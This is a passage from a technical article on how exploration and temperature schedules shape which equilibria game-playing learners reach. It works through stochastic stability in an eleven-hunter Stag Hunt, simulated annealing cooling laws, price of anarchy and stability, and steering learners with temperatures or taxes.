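where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the probabilities of cheating. As all the temperatures fall to zero in a fixed ratio, $x_1+x_2$ approaches 0.5. At equal temperatures, each agent ends up cheating 25% of the time. If agent 1 stays three times as hot as agent 2, agent 1 ends at 36% and agent 2 at 14%.

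Every agent's payoff is zero in all these equilibria, but the payoffs differ between equilibria if agent 3 must also pay agent 2 one unit whenever agent 1 cheats. Agents 2 and 3 can't influence this payment, so it doesn't affect learning. Agent 2 then earns 0.25 on average after cooling at equal temperatures, and 0.36 when agent 1's temperature stays three times as high as the others'. There is only one QRE at every set of positive temperatures, but the Nash equilibrium that the agents approach still depends on their relative temperatures as they cool to zero.

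## How slowly must random exploration fade to erase history?

The smooth Q-learning equation averages out chance, so agents who have settled near a stable QRE stay there until a change in temperature removes that equilibrium. Real learners choose at random, so several agents in a finite group can happen to explore in the same period. If enough of them do, the others respond by switching too. This may be very unlikely in any one period, but it will happen eventually if the group keeps exploring at a constant rate. If exploration fades, the starting point stops mattering only if the fading is slow enough.

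### Eleven hunters who make mistakes

*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) models a finite population whose members move towards the action currently doing better, but occasionally switch at random. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) models players who respond to an incomplete record of past play and occasionally make mistakes. In both models, rare mistakes determine where the players spend most of their time.

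Suppose eleven hunters play the Stag Hunt against one another. In each period, every hunter independently switches action by mistake with probability $\epsilon$. Everyone then sees how many are hunting stag and chooses the best reply for the next period. Stag is the best reply if more than 60% of the group, or at least seven hunters, hunt it. All eleven therefore hunt the same thing after each round of replies.

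Leaving stag takes five mistakes in the same period, because the six remaining stag hunters are too few, and leaving hare takes seven. For small $\epsilon$, the probabilities of these events are about $462\,\epsilon^5$ and $330\,\epsilon^7$, where 462 and 330 are the numbers of ways to choose five and seven of the eleven hunters. The exact probabilities give the following averages.

| Mistake rate | Periods before leaving stag | Periods before leaving hare | Share of time at hare |
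|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 509 | 96.2% |
| 0.1 | 364 | 44,000 | 99.2% |
| 0.01 | 23 million | 314 billion | 99.993% |

The starting point has no effect on these long-run shares. As the mistake rate goes to zero, the share at hare approaches 100%, because leaving hare takes two more mistakes than leaving stag and each mistake becomes less likely. A state is stochastically stable if it keeps a positive share of the time in this limit. Kandori and colleagues proved that in symmetric two-by-two coordination games the stochastically stable state is the risk-dominant equilibrium.

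However, at any constant mistake rate the hunters never settle, because they keep leaving hare and returning to it. They may also take far too long to reach hare. At a mistake rate of 1%, a group that starts at stag stays there for 23 million periods on average.

### Log-linear learning

The hunters' mistakes are equally likely whatever they cost. In log-linear learning, costly mistakes are rarer. At each step, chance picks one agent, who chooses an action by softmax, given what the others are currently doing. The others repeat their last actions. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *Randomization to Balance Performance under Nominal and Compromised Communication*, use this rule for agents that share out resources. They credit its main property to work by Blume in 1993 and by Marden and Shamma in 2012. In an exact potential game, the long-run probability of each combination of actions $a$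 is

$$\pi_T(a) = \frac{e^{\Phi(a)/T}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\Phi(a')/T}}$$

where $\Phi$ is the potential. As the temperature falls, the probability concentrates on the combination with the highest potential.

With two hunters, the potential is highest when both hunt hare. At a temperature of 0.2, both hunt hare 92% of the time and both hunt stag 8% of the time. At 0.1, both hunt hare 99.3% of the time.

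To leave stag, one hunter must choose hare and lose 1, which has a probability of about $e^{-1/T}$. If the partner happens to move next, the partner will probably switch too. Leaving hare starts with a loss of 1.5, so it is less likely by a factor of about $e^{0.5/T}$. In the long run, the hare equilibrium is more likely than the stag equilibrium by the same factor.

Smooth Q-learning uses the same softmax rule as log-linear learning, but its agents respond to the average of what their partners do. At low temperature, a partner who chooses hare once in 20,000 periods barely changes that average. In log-linear learning, that one choice can lead the other hunter to choose hare too.

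### Letting the mistakes fade

Suppose the eleven hunters' mistake rate falls in proportion to $t^{-a}$, where $t$ is the number of periods so far. The probability of leaving stag in period $t$ is then proportional to $t^{-5a}$, and the probability of leaving hare is proportional to $t^{-7a}$.

By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, a standard result in probability, exits eventually stop if the sum of these probabilities over all periods is finite. If the sum is infinite, the group cannot stay at that equilibrium forever. The sum of $t^{-b}$ is finite when $b$ is above 1 and infinite otherwise, so exits from stag stop only if $a$ is above 1/5, and exits from hare only if it is above 1/7.

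| Exponent $a$ | What happens in the long run |
|---|---|
| Up to 1/7 | The hunters move between stag and hare forever, but the probability of finding them at hare approaches 1 |
| Above 1/7 and up to 1/5 | The hunters settle at hare for good |
| Above 1/5 | The hunters settle for good, and it can be at either |

*Evolution, Population Growth, and History Dependence* (Sandholm and Pauzner, 1997) gives the two critical exponents for the general case of $M$ players and a threshold $x^*$ above one half. They are $1/([Mx^*]+1)$ and $1/(M-[Mx^*])$, where square brackets mean rounding down.

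Hunters can leave hare infinitely often even though the probability of finding them there approaches 1. Sandholm and Pauzner compare this to tossing a series of coins whose chance of tails slowly approaches zero. If that chance falls slowly enough, tails keeps coming up forever, but less and less often.

The starting point has no influence on the long-run outcome for any exponent up to 1/5, but these schedules reduce the mistake rate very slowly. At an exponent of 1/5, the group's total playing time must grow 32-fold to halve the mistake rate and 100,000-fold to cut it to a tenth. At 1/7, the factors are 128 and ten million.

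When exploration fades faster, the group often keeps doing whatever it did first. If the mistake rate is $0.2/\sqrt t$, hunters who start at the stag equilibrium have about a 92% chance of never leaving it. A mistake rate that falls by a fixed percentage each period fades faster than any power of $t$, so the group can also stay at either equilibrium.

The thresholds describe what happens over infinite time, and a real training run can end long before they matter. Suppose the mistake rate starts at 0.2 and falls with an exponent of exactly 1/5. The hunters are certain to leave stag eventually, but the chance that they have not done so after a million periods is still about one in five.

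### The cooling law of simulated annealing

Optimisation researchers found the same kind of threshold in simulated annealing, a method that tries to minimise an objective function by proposing small random changes to a solution. It accepts every change that lowers the function's value, and accepts a change that raises it by $d$ with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature. At high temperature the search can escape a local minimum, a solution better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

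Hajek (1988), in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing*, gave the exact condition for success. If the temperature is

$$T(t) = \frac{c}{\ln(1+t)}$$

the probability of being at a lowest-cost solution approaches 1 if and only if $c$ is at least the depth of the deepest local minimum that is not a global one. The depth is how far the cost has to rise before the search can reach a global minimum.

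On this schedule, the chance of a climb of height $d$ at time $t$ is about $t^{-d/c}$, and the sum of these chances is infinite only if $c \ge d$. For the eleven hunters, if each mistake counts as a climb of height 1, then stag has a depth of 5, a mistake rate of $t^{-a}$ corresponds to $c = 1/a$, and Hajek's condition becomes $a \le 1/5$. The depth of hare doesn't appear in the condition because hare is the global minimum, and convergence doesn't require the search to leave it.

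Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis (1992), in *Simulated Annealing*, explain the law by how long the starting point affects the search. At a fixed temperature $T$, that effect takes about $e^{d^*/T}$ steps to fade, where $d^*$ is the critical depth. A logarithmic schedule $T(t) = c/\log t$ stays near each temperature for many times that long if $c$ is above $d^*$, but for only a small fraction of that time if $c$ is below $d^*$.

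Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis also warn against relying on Hajek's law in practice. The constants in the convergence results are often larger than the number of possible solutions, so the results don't show that annealing is better than checking every solution. Theory at the time also gave no convincing reason to prefer a falling temperature to a constant one. In the experiments they review, researchers multiplied the temperature by a fixed factor below 1 at each step, which lowers it much faster than Hajek's law allows, and the results were mixed. On the problem of dividing a network into two parts, annealing was at best about 5% better than traditional methods given the same computing time. On the travelling salesman problem, it consistently did worse than the best specialised algorithm.

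### Larger groups and longer waits

In *Evolution with Changing Mutation Rates*, Robles (1998) studied mistake rates that change over time, including rates that fall to zero. If behaviour becomes independent of the starting point, it matches the prediction for a constant, very small mistake rate. But the conditions for this independence become stricter as the population grows.

With 110 hunters instead of eleven, the group stops hunting stag only if 44 hunters make mistakes at the same time, so the decay exponent of the mistake rate can be at most 1/44. At that limit, halving the mistake rate takes about 18 trillion times as long as the group has already played.

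A large group can be practically stuck even if exploration never fades. At a constant mistake rate of 10%, eleven hunters take 364 periods on average to leave the stag equilibrium, and 110 hunters take more than $10^{15}$. Sandholm and Pauzner show that when the mistake rate is small enough, history should determine the outcome unless the time span is more than exponential in the population size.

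Sandholm and Pauzner also show that population growth has the same effect as fading mistakes. If the mistake rate is constant but the population grows faster than a certain multiple of $\ln t$, the players eventually settle at one equilibrium, which can be either one. With any growth at least proportional to $\ln t$, the probability that they never leave the first equilibrium they play approaches 1 as the mistake rate goes to zero. Local interaction, where each player deals only with a few neighbours, may be an exception. The number of mistakes needed to disturb the risk-dominated equilibrium then does not grow with the population, so Sandholm and Pauzner think the players would probably still settle at the risk-dominant equilibrium.

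*Stochastic stability and time-dependent mutations* (Pak, 2008) extended the theory to a broad class of models in which transition probabilities are roughly polynomial in the mistake rate. A limiting distribution exists if the mistake rate falls slowly enough and does not fluctuate too much. The required speed depends mainly on the coradius of an equilibrium, which is the number of mistakes needed to reach it from the worst starting point. The coradius is 5 for hare and 7 for stag, and the smaller number sets the bound, so the exponent is again at most 1/5.

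Counting all the mistakes on the way to an equilibrium can be too cautious when they don't have to happen together. Benaïm, Bravo and Faure (2026), in *On the Occupation Measure of Evolution Models with Vanishing Mutations*, replace the coradius with an energy barrier, which is never larger. In one example, the states form a line that extends $N$ steps on either side of the middle. Each step towards the middle takes $b$ mistakes, and each step outwards takes at least as many. The middle has a coradius of $bN$ but an energy barrier of only $b$, because the process can settle after every step.

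Benaïm and colleagues prove that if the exponent is below $1/(2e)$, where $e$ is the energy barrier, the share of time spent in each state converges to the stochastically stable distribution. For the eleven hunters, $e$ is 5, so the theorem covers exponents below 1/10. A refinement for processes that stand still when nobody makes a mistake raises this limit to 1/5. Convergence may be very slow. With the exponent that gives the general theorem's best guarantee, the error bound shrinks roughly as $t^{-1/12}$, so halving the bound takes about 4,000 times as long.

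Reducing the mistake rate over time can also shorten the wait for hare. When the mistake rate is constant, a lower rate makes hare more dominant in the long run but slower to reach. Aiba (2015), in *Waiting times in evolutionary dynamics with time-decreasing noise*, uses results from simulated annealing to show that expected waiting times need not grow without limit if the noise starts high and then falls. If the eleven hunters' mistake rate starts at 0.2 and falls with an exponent of 1/10, they leave stag after roughly a hundred periods on average, because most of the early periods are noisy. Hare becomes more stable as the noise fades.

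The exponent still has to be low enough. At exactly 1/5, the hunters are certain to leave stag eventually, but their expected waiting time is infinite because a small share of groups take extremely long to do so.

### When mistakes depend on the situation

All of these results assume something about how mistake rates differ between states. Bergin and Lipman (1996) argue in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* that the choice of equilibrium depends entirely on this assumption. If mistakes represent experimentation, players who already earn the highest possible payoff have little reason to experiment, while players stuck at a worse equilibrium have more.

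Their example is a coordination game with the same 60% threshold as the Stag Hunt. They set the mistake rate at $\epsilon$ near the risk-dominant equilibrium and $\epsilon^\alpha$ near the one with the higher payoff. In a large population, any $\alpha$ above 3/2 reverses the usual prediction. For the eleven hunters, $\alpha$ only needs to exceed 7/5. With $\alpha = 1.5$, leaving stag has a probability of order $\epsilon^{7.5}$, compared with $\epsilon^7$ for leaving hare. The hunters then spend about 65% of their time at stag when $\epsilon$ is 0.1, and 87% when it is 0.01.

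The same change affects fading schedules. If the mistake rate falls as $t^{-a}$ at hare and $t^{-1.5a}$ at stag, the hunters stop leaving stag when $a$ is above 1/7.5, but they keep leaving hare unless $a$ exceeds 1/7. When $a$ is between these two values, they are certain to settle at stag.

Bergin and Lipman prove that any long-run distribution that is possible without mistakes is also the limit for some choice of mistake rates that all go to zero. Without restrictions on how mistake rates vary, adding rare mistakes therefore doesn't rule out any of these distributions.

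The theorem requires some mistake rates to vanish faster than others. If hunters at stag always make a tenth as many mistakes as hunters at hare, hare is still selected in the limit. But hare becomes the more common outcome only when the mistake rate at hare is below about 0.4%, and by then the hunters leave stag about once in 300 trillion periods.

One reply to Bergin and Lipman derives the mistake rates from the players' incentives. According to *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005), van Damme and Weibull modelled mistakes in 1998 as a compromise between the payoff lost through a mistake and the effort of avoiding it. In their model, players make fewer mistakes at the risk-dominant equilibrium, which supports the original prediction. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* attributes this result to the players' attention to payoff losses rather than to the effort of control.

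The disagreement is partly about whether players experiment less when they earn more or when they would lose more by making a mistake. Hunters earn more at stag, so the first kind of player will be steadier there. But they lose more from a mistake at hare, so the second kind will be steadier at hare. A program that lowers its exploration rate as its rewards rise is the first kind. Softmax learners are the second kind, because adding the same amount to all their payoffs doesn't change their choices.

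Mistake rates can also depend on experience. Bergin and Lipman describe 1995 work by Blume in which the mistake rate in each state falls quickly as players visit that state more often. This again allows several long-run outcomes, because the states players happen to visit early become the hardest to leave.

Mistakes whose probability depends on payoffs can even favour an outcome that isn't an equilibrium. In an example from Pak, which Benaïm and colleagues analyse further, two players earn 2 and 1 if their actions match and nothing if they don't. Each normally replies to the other's last action. A player experiments with probability $\epsilon$ after earning less than the other player, and with probability $\epsilon^2$ otherwise.

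When the players match, player 2 earns less than player 1 and experiments fairly often, which breaks the match. Both players then keep switching at the same time and missing each other until one of them experiments. They experiment much less often while mismatched, because their payoffs are equal at zero. As $\epsilon$ goes to zero, the players spend nearly all their time mismatched and earning nothing.

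The players alternate between the two mismatches, so history can survive here in a different form. An observer might predict from where the players started which mismatch they will be at in an even-numbered period. Pak's theorem implies that this memory disappears for exponents up to 1/3, and Pak proves that it persists for exponents above 1/2 and up to 1. The share of time spent at each mismatch converges to one half for any exponent below 1/2.

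### Averaged learners and random learners

The averaged equation and the theory of rare mistakes can give opposite predictions for the same game because they take limits in a different order. Sandholm, in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, explains that a large population follows the averaged equation closely over any finite time span. Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, give probabilistic bounds on how long such a population takes to leave the neighbourhood of a stable state. Players stay where the equation puts them if the population becomes large first, but rare mistakes determine which equilibrium they reach if time becomes long first. Sandholm and Pauzner report that Binmore, Samuelson and Vaughan reached this conclusion in 1995 and considered the averaged equation the better guide in most cases, because rare mistakes take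 so long to move the population.

For Q-learners, a small learning rate has a similar effect to a large population. Each Q-value then averages many rewards, so a few exploratory choices hardly change it, and only a long, unlikely run of them can move the agents to another equilibrium.

The difference also affects which equilibrium slow cooling selects. In Zhang's three-action game, slow cooling leads averaged learners to action 2, where the potential is 5, rather than action 1, where it is 6. Log-linear learners favour action 1 and, at a constant temperature of 0.2, spend about 99% of their time there in the long run.

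Log-linear learners moving from action 2 to action 1 must pass through combinations of actions where the potential is only 2. The depth is therefore 3, and by Hajek's reasoning the temperature can fall no faster than $3/\ln t$. Cooling to 0.1 on this schedule takes $e^{30}$ steps, or about ten trillion.

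## How far can a schedule raise or lower collective payoffs?

If exploration ends at zero, the agents finish at or near a Nash equilibrium, so the schedule's lasting effect depends on how much the collective payoff differs between equilibria. Economists and computer scientists measure this with two ratios. The price of anarchy is the highest possible collective payoff divided by the collective payoff at the worst equilibrium, and the price of stability is the same maximum divided by the collective payoff at the best equilibrium.

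In the Stag Hunt, the stag equilibrium gives the highest collective payoff, 6, and the hare equilibrium gives 3, so the price of stability is 1 and the price of anarchy is 2. A schedule that moves the hunters from stag to hare halves their collective payoff. No schedule that ends at an equilibrium can do worse in this game, but that limit does not carry over to other games.

### Gains and losses without limit

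Leonardos and Piliouras prove that for any number $M$, there is a game in which exploration divides every agent's final payoff by at least $M$, and another in which it multiplies every payoff by at least $M$. Both effects occur from a whole region of starting points, even if only one agent explores.

A small change to the Stag Hunt shows why. The table gives the payoff to either agent, with $M$ above 1.

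| Own action | Partner takes action 1 | Partner takes action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $M$ | 0 |
| 2 | $M - 0.5$ | 1 |

An agent that deviates alone loses 0.5 at the action 1 equilibrium and 1 at the action 2 equilibrium, so action 2 is risk-dominant. Action 1 is the better choice only if the partner takes it more than two-thirds of the time. If both agents start out taking action 1 more often than that, they end at action 1 and earn $M$ each when they hardly explore, but end at action 2 and earn 1 each when they explore enough and then cool.

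$M$ has no effect on any of this because it cancels out of the payoff difference between an agent's two actions. If the partner takes action 1 with probability $p$, the advantage of action 1 over action 2 is $0.5p - (1-p)$. Almost all of the value of the action 1 equilibrium comes from the partner's action, but an agent learns only from the difference between the payoffs of its own actions. The agents therefore follow the same path whether $M$ is 2 or 1,000, and equal temperatures above 0.161 remove the better equilibrium in either case.

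Exploration by one agent can be enough to move both agents from action 1 to action 2, because the other agent reacts to it. If agent 1's temperature is above $0.5/\ln 2$, or about 0.72, agent 1 takes action 1 less than two-thirds of the time even when agent 2 always takes action 1. Action 2 is then better for agent 2, however little agent 2 explores. Once agent 2 has switched, agent 1 follows as its temperature falls.

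Changing one payoff reverses the result. Suppose an agent that takes action 1 alone earns 0.75 instead of 0. The loss from deviating from the action 2 equilibrium falls to 0.25, so action 1 becomes risk-dominant. Agents that start below one-third and hardly explore stay at action 2 and earn 1 each. Enough exploration moves them to action 1, where they earn $M$.

In their proof, Leonardos and Piliouras use these two games with every payoff doubled, which leaves the ratios unchanged. They treat any rise in exploration above the agents' thresholds as enough to cause the switch, but the pulses in the Stag Hunt show that the rise must also last long enough. The theorem still holds because it requires only that some schedule causes the switch.

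The factor $M$ also depends on the zero point of the payoff scale. Adding 100 to every payoff does not change how the agents learn, but when $M$ is 100, it changes the ratio from 100 to 1 to 200 to 101. The difference of $M - 1$ per agent does not depend on the zero point, and it can also be arbitrarily large.

Bounded regret, a common guarantee for learning algorithms, doesn't prevent such losses. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned in total by playing the best fixed strategy against what the others actually did. Leonardos and Piliouras show that under smooth Q-learning at constant temperatures, regret stays below a fixed bound in every game, if payoffs include the entropy bonus for exploring. But two agents who have settled at action 2 have almost no regret, because taking action 1 against a partner who takes action 2 would have earned them less. Regret is calculated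 with the others' behaviour held fixed, so it doesn't measure the loss here, which comes from both agents having changed.

### Payoffs along the Stag Hunt path

When both hunters choose stag with probability $x$, each earns on average

$$u(x) = 2.5x^2 - x + 1.5$$

The next table follows this payoff as the hunters slowly heat up from the stag equilibrium and then cool down again.

| Stage | Temperature | Probability of stag | Payoff per hunter |
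|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1 | 0.99995 | 3.00 |
| Heating | 0.3 | 0.948 | 2.80 |
| Heating | 0.35 | 0.883 | 2.57 |
| At the fold | 0.363 | 0.824 | 2.37 |
| After the fall | 0.363 | 0.018 | 1.48 |
| Further heating | 0.72 | 0.20 | 1.40 |
| Further heating | 10 | 0.49 | 1.62 |
| Cooled again | 0.1 | almost 0 | 1.50 |

Up to the fold, the hunters lose payoff because they choose more randomly, and cooling would restore it. The fall lowers each hunter's payoff by another 0.89, and cooling afterwards recovers only 0.02 of that.

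Hunters who choose completely at random earn 1.625 each, slightly more than the 1.5 they earn at the hare equilibrium, because they both happen to hunt stag a quarter of the time. Hunters who start at a very high temperature and cool slowly therefore end up slightly worse off than when they started. Their payoff first falls to 1.40, because a hunter who still occasionally tries stag usually does so alone, and then rises to 1.5. Someone who saw only the final rise would conclude that reducing exploration was helping.

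In the game with $M$, the loss is larger. When $M$ is 100, two agents choosing at random earn about 50 each, but slow cooling reduces this to 1.

### Selecting the best Nash equilibrium

Yang and colleagues study what a designer can achieve by setting each agent's temperature. Their first general result covers two-by-two coordination games in which exactly one pure equilibrium has the highest collective payoff of any outcome. They prove that temporarily changing the temperatures can bring the agents to this equilibrium in every case but one. The designer thereby replaces the price of anarchy with the price of stability, which is 1 in these games.

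If both agents lose more by deviating from the best equilibrium than from the other one, the designer can reach the best one by heating one agent until only one QRE remains and then cooling both. In Pareto Coordination, this moves the agents from an equilibrium with a collective payoff of 2 to one with 3.3. If one agent loses more by deviating from the first equilibrium and the other agent loses more by deviating from the second, the designer can reach either equilibrium by heating and cooling the agents in the right order.

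The exception is a game such as the Stag Hunt, where both agents lose more by deviating from the worse equilibrium than from the better one. Once both hunters choose stag less than half the time, hare is the better choice for each, and exploration can raise their probability of choosing stag to one half at most. No schedule can therefore bring them back to the stag equilibrium, even if the designer sets the two temperatures separately. The designer can only protect a stag equilibrium that the hunters have already reached, by keeping exploration low.

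In games with more actions, too little exploration can also lower payoffs. When Leonardos and Piliouras simulated a ten-action matching game, every run with strong exploration reached the best match, worth 10. With weaker exploration, the average payoff was 8.559.

With more than two agents, the result can depend on whether they update at the same time. *The price of anarchy and stability in general noisy best-response dynamics* (Penna, 2015) examines what happens as the noise becomes very small, both in log-linear learning, where one agent updates at a time, and in a version where any group of agents may update together.

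His main example is load balancing, in which each agent has a job and wants to run it on a lightly loaded machine. The cost is the load on the busiest machine, so the price of anarchy is now the cost of the worst outcome divided by the lowest possible cost. For ten machines, the worst Nash equilibrium costs up to 1.82 times the minimum. If agents update one at a time, the noise selects better equilibria, and the ratio is at most 1.5. If they can update together, the ratio rises to 10.

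Suppose there are 99 equal jobs, and the best arrangement puts at most 10 on any machine. If many job owners notice the same lightly loaded machine and move at once, they can all end up on it. Penna proves that with simultaneous updates, every arrangement of these jobs keeps some long-run probability as the noise vanishes, including the one with all 99 jobs on a single machine.

Simultaneous updates are sometimes harmless. In another of his examples, $n$ agents choose among parallel links and split the cost of each link with its other users. The worst Nash equilibrium costs $n$ times the minimum. If one link is cheaper than all the others, everyone ends up on it as the noise vanishes, with either kind of updating. Unlike in load balancing, agents in this game benefit from making the same choice as others.

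### Doing better than every Nash equilibrium

In the cases so far, exploration stops once an equilibrium has been selected. Yang and colleagues' second result concerns coordination games in which the best outcome is not an equilibrium. They show that lasting exploration in these games can lead to a higher collective payoff than any Nash equilibrium.

Their example contains two small bonuses. With the bonuses set at 0.1 and 0.05, the payoffs are as follows, with agent 1's first.

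| | Agent 2 takes action 1 | Agent 2 takes action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 takes action 1 | 0.1, 1.1 | 1, 1 |
| Agent 1 takes action 2 | 0, 0 | 1.05, 0.05 |

The two pure equilibria, in which both agents take the same action, have collective payoffs of 1.2 and 1.1. The highest collective payoff is 2, when agent 1 takes action 1 and agent 2 takes action 2. This outcome is not stable, because agent 2 can gain 0.1 by switching to action 1, which lowers agent 1's payoff by 0.9.

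If agent 2 explores heavily, it takes action 2 about half the time, because the 0.1 it could gain hardly affects its choices. Agent 1 still does slightly better with action 1, and almost always takes it if its own temperature is close to zero. The pair then reaches the best outcome about half the time.

| Agent 2's temperature | Agent 2 takes action 2 | Payoff to agent 1 | Payoff to agent 2 | Collective payoff |
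|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| 0.1 | 27% | 0.34 | 1.07 | 1.42 |
| 1 | 48% | 0.53 | 1.05 | 1.58 |
| Very high | 50% | 0.55 | 1.05 | 1.60 |

As the bonuses shrink towards zero, the payoff at the best equilibrium is about 1, and exploration raises the payoff to about 1.5, out of a maximum of 2.

The gain occurs only if agent 1 explores little. If both agents choose at random, the collective payoff is only 1.075, which is lower than at either equilibrium. Annealing agent 2's exploration to zero would also remove the gain, because agent 2 would go back to taking action 1.

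At the best outcome, each agent would gain by switching alone, and the two switches lead to different equilibria. If no payoff is negative, the collective payoffs of these equilibria add up to more than that of the best outcome, so the better equilibrium yields more than half the maximum. The price of stability is therefore at most 2. If one agent explores so much that the pair spends half its time at the best outcome and half at the better equilibrium, the average collective payoff is at least three-quarters of the maximum. This lowers the bound on the ratio from 2 to 4/3.

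Yang and colleagues can guarantee less if both agents lose more by deviating from the worse equilibrium than from the better one. The explorer's partner then switches before the explorer is equally likely to take either action. If the explorer's probability of taking the new action can reach only $q$ before the partner switches, the guaranteed ratio is $2/(1+q)$, which is 1.67 when $q$ is 0.2. The agents must also start near the better equilibrium in this case, because too much exploration would permanently move them away from it.

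Lasting exploration can help even more in games where self-interest leads everyone to the same bad outcome. Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025), in *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, study drivers who choose between two ordinary routes and a third that crosses between them. The crossing route is always at least as fast for the individual driver, but it adds to the congestion on both of the others. If a share $c$ of a large group takes it and the rest split equally, the average travel cost is

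$$1.5 + \tfrac12 c^2$$

At the Nash equilibrium, everyone takes the crossing route and the cost is 2. If everyone chose at random, a third would take it and the cost would be 1.56, close to the minimum of 1.5. At the QRE for a temperature of 0.1, about 70% take it and the cost is 1.74. In this game, every reduction in exploration raises the cost at the QRE, even though each driver is choosing better routes for themselves.

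Individual Q-learners in this game don't always settle. Carissimo and colleagues simulated epsilon-greedy learners with constant exploration and found that travel costs can cycle, dropping suddenly from the Nash equilibrium level towards the best outcome and then slowly rising again. On average, costs are lower than at the equilibrium. Hussain and colleagues prove that if learners' average regret vanishes and their strategies, averaged over time, approach an equilibrium, their long-run collective payoff is at least as high as at that equilibrium, even if they never settle there. Their payoff may still be lower at first.

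In many social dilemmas, a moderate amount of exploration is best. In simulations from *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas* (2024), average contributions to the group first rise with temperature and then fall towards 0.5, the level reached when agents contribute at random.

Exploration that leads agents to a good outcome can lower their payoffs if it continues. In the Prisoner's Dilemma of Geng and colleagues, where moderate exploration leads to cooperation, mutual cooperation gives each agent a payoff of 4 per period, but after any defection the environment has only a 5% chance of recovering in each period. Agents who each defect by accident 1% of the time therefore average about 2.8, and agents who do so 5% of the time average about 1.3. Once the agents cooperate, slowly reducing exploration raises their average payoff considerably.

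### What the designer must know and control

The two games with $M$ differ only in what an agent earns by taking action 1 alone, and the risk-dominant equilibrium changes when this payoff passes 0.5. If $M$ is 100, a designer who can't tell whether this payoff is 0.45 or 0.55 can't predict whether each agent will earn 1 or 100 under slow cooling.

An observer could tell from the agents' choices which equilibrium cooling selects, but not whether it is the better one. Agents make the same choices for every value of $M$, including values below 1, for which action 2 is the better equilibrium. The designer therefore has to measure the payoffs. Yang and colleagues make the same point when they reduce games to the losses from deviating, which preserves the equilibria but not which outcome is best. They deliberately limit their analysis to small games because, in a model with, say, 20 independent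 parameters, they expect so many sudden changes in the equilibria that small errors in the payoffs would invalidate any prediction.

The designer also needs to know which equilibrium the agents are near and how fast they learn, and must be able to set each agent's temperature separately. Setting temperatures leaves the payoffs unchanged but requires control over the learning algorithms, whereas paying or taxing agents requires the power to change payoffs. *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (2026) points out that an ordinary player usually lacks this power, so steering learners with payments requires a mediator who has it.

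When agents have separate owners, some owners may not accept the temperatures that are best for the group. In the example with the two bonuses, agent 2 does all the exploring and loses 0.05, while agent 1 gains 0.45, so agent 2's owner would have no reason to agree without compensation. Carissimo and colleagues find the same conflict over learning rates. Drivers do best as a group when they all learn quickly from their own trips and slowly from other drivers' trips, but each driver would gain by doing the opposite. When every owner chooses settings selfishly, the improvement over the Nash equilibrium mostly or entirely disappears.

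Yang and colleagues consider a temporary schedule relatively undemanding for the designer, because the total effort is finite, whereas payments usually have to continue. But the agents also lose payoff while they explore. In the game where one equilibrium gives the agents payoffs of 10 and 2 and the other gives them 5 and 4, the schedule that moves them to the better equilibrium produces the following collective payoffs.

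| Stage | Temperatures of agents 1 and 2 | Collective payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Start, near the worse equilibrium | 1 and 2 | 7.5 |
| Peak | 5 and 2 | 5.1 |
| Agent 1 cooled | 1 and 2 | 8.7 |
| Both cooled | 0 and 0 | 12 |

If both agents are instead cooled immediately, they stay at the worse equilibrium, with a collective payoff of 9. The collective payoff per time unit is 3.9 lower than this at the peak and 3 higher at the better equilibrium. The agents therefore need about 1.3 time units at the better equilibrium to make up for each one spent at the peak.

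Most of this loss is avoidable, because agent 1's temperature only has to pass 1.51. If the designer heats agent 1 to 2 instead of 5, the agents together earn 8.0 once they settle at the remaining QRE. But stopping just above 1.51 would be a mistake, because play moves very slowly near a fold and the agents would spend a long time earning less than 6.

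## Can a temporary change in payoffs do the same?

A designer who cannot change the agents' learning programs may still be able to tax or pay them. For softmax learners, a tax on everything an agent earns works like extra exploration, because the softmax formula depends only on payoffs divided by temperature. If an agent keeps a share $s$ of every payoff, then

$$\exp\Big(\frac{s\,r_i}{T}\Big) = \exp\Big(\frac{r_i}{T/s}\Big)$$

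so the QRE are the same as they would be without the tax at temperature $T/s$. A 50% tax doubles the effective temperature, and an 80% tax multiplies it by five. A proportional subsidy acts like cooling. A fixed fee has no effect on behaviour, because it lowers the payoff of every action equally.

In the Stag Hunt, a tax of about 72% on both hunters' payoffs raises their effective temperature from 0.1 to the critical value of 0.363. If the tax is higher than that and lasts long enough, they switch to hare and keep hunting it after the tax ends.

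A tax acts more slowly than a change in temperature. It changes only the rewards, so a softmax learner's choices shift gradually as its Q-values adjust, whereas a change in temperature shifts them immediately. With a learning rate of 0.01, the jump in temperature to 0.5 had to last about 470 updates to move the settled stag hunters to hare, while the equivalent tax of 80% has to last about 700.

The equivalence fails for epsilon-greedy learners because they explore at the same rate whatever the payoffs are, and a proportional tax does not change which action is best. A sudden tax can still mislead them for a while. A hunter who nearly always hunts stag soon learns that the payoff for stag has fallen, but keeps a Q-value for hare from before the tax.

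### Taxing two players and then stopping

Wolpert and colleagues propose using this equivalence to influence people. They assume an outside authority can change taxes but not a person's temperature, which they treat as a fixed trait. This requires that people do not start choosing more or less carefully when their payoffs shrink, an assumption they present as natural but not the only one possible.

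The paper's main claim is that an authority can leave both players better off by imposing taxes gradually and then removing them. Its example is the Battle of the Sexes with all payoffs made negative, so the players want to avoid matching.

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays top | −2, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays bottom | 0, 0 | −1, −2 |

Each player loses two-thirds on average at the mixed equilibrium and nothing at the two pure equilibria, top-right and bottom-left. With both temperatures at 0.2 and equal taxes, the solutions to the QRE equations form a path from near the mixed equilibrium to top-right.

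| Tax on both players | Probability of top, and of right | Payoff to each player, before tax |
|---|---|---|
| None, at the start | 0.73 | −0.59 |
| 33%, rising | 0.81 | −0.45 |
| 38% | 0.88 | −0.32 |
| 33%, falling | 0.94 | −0.18 |
| None, at the end | 0.99 | −0.02 |

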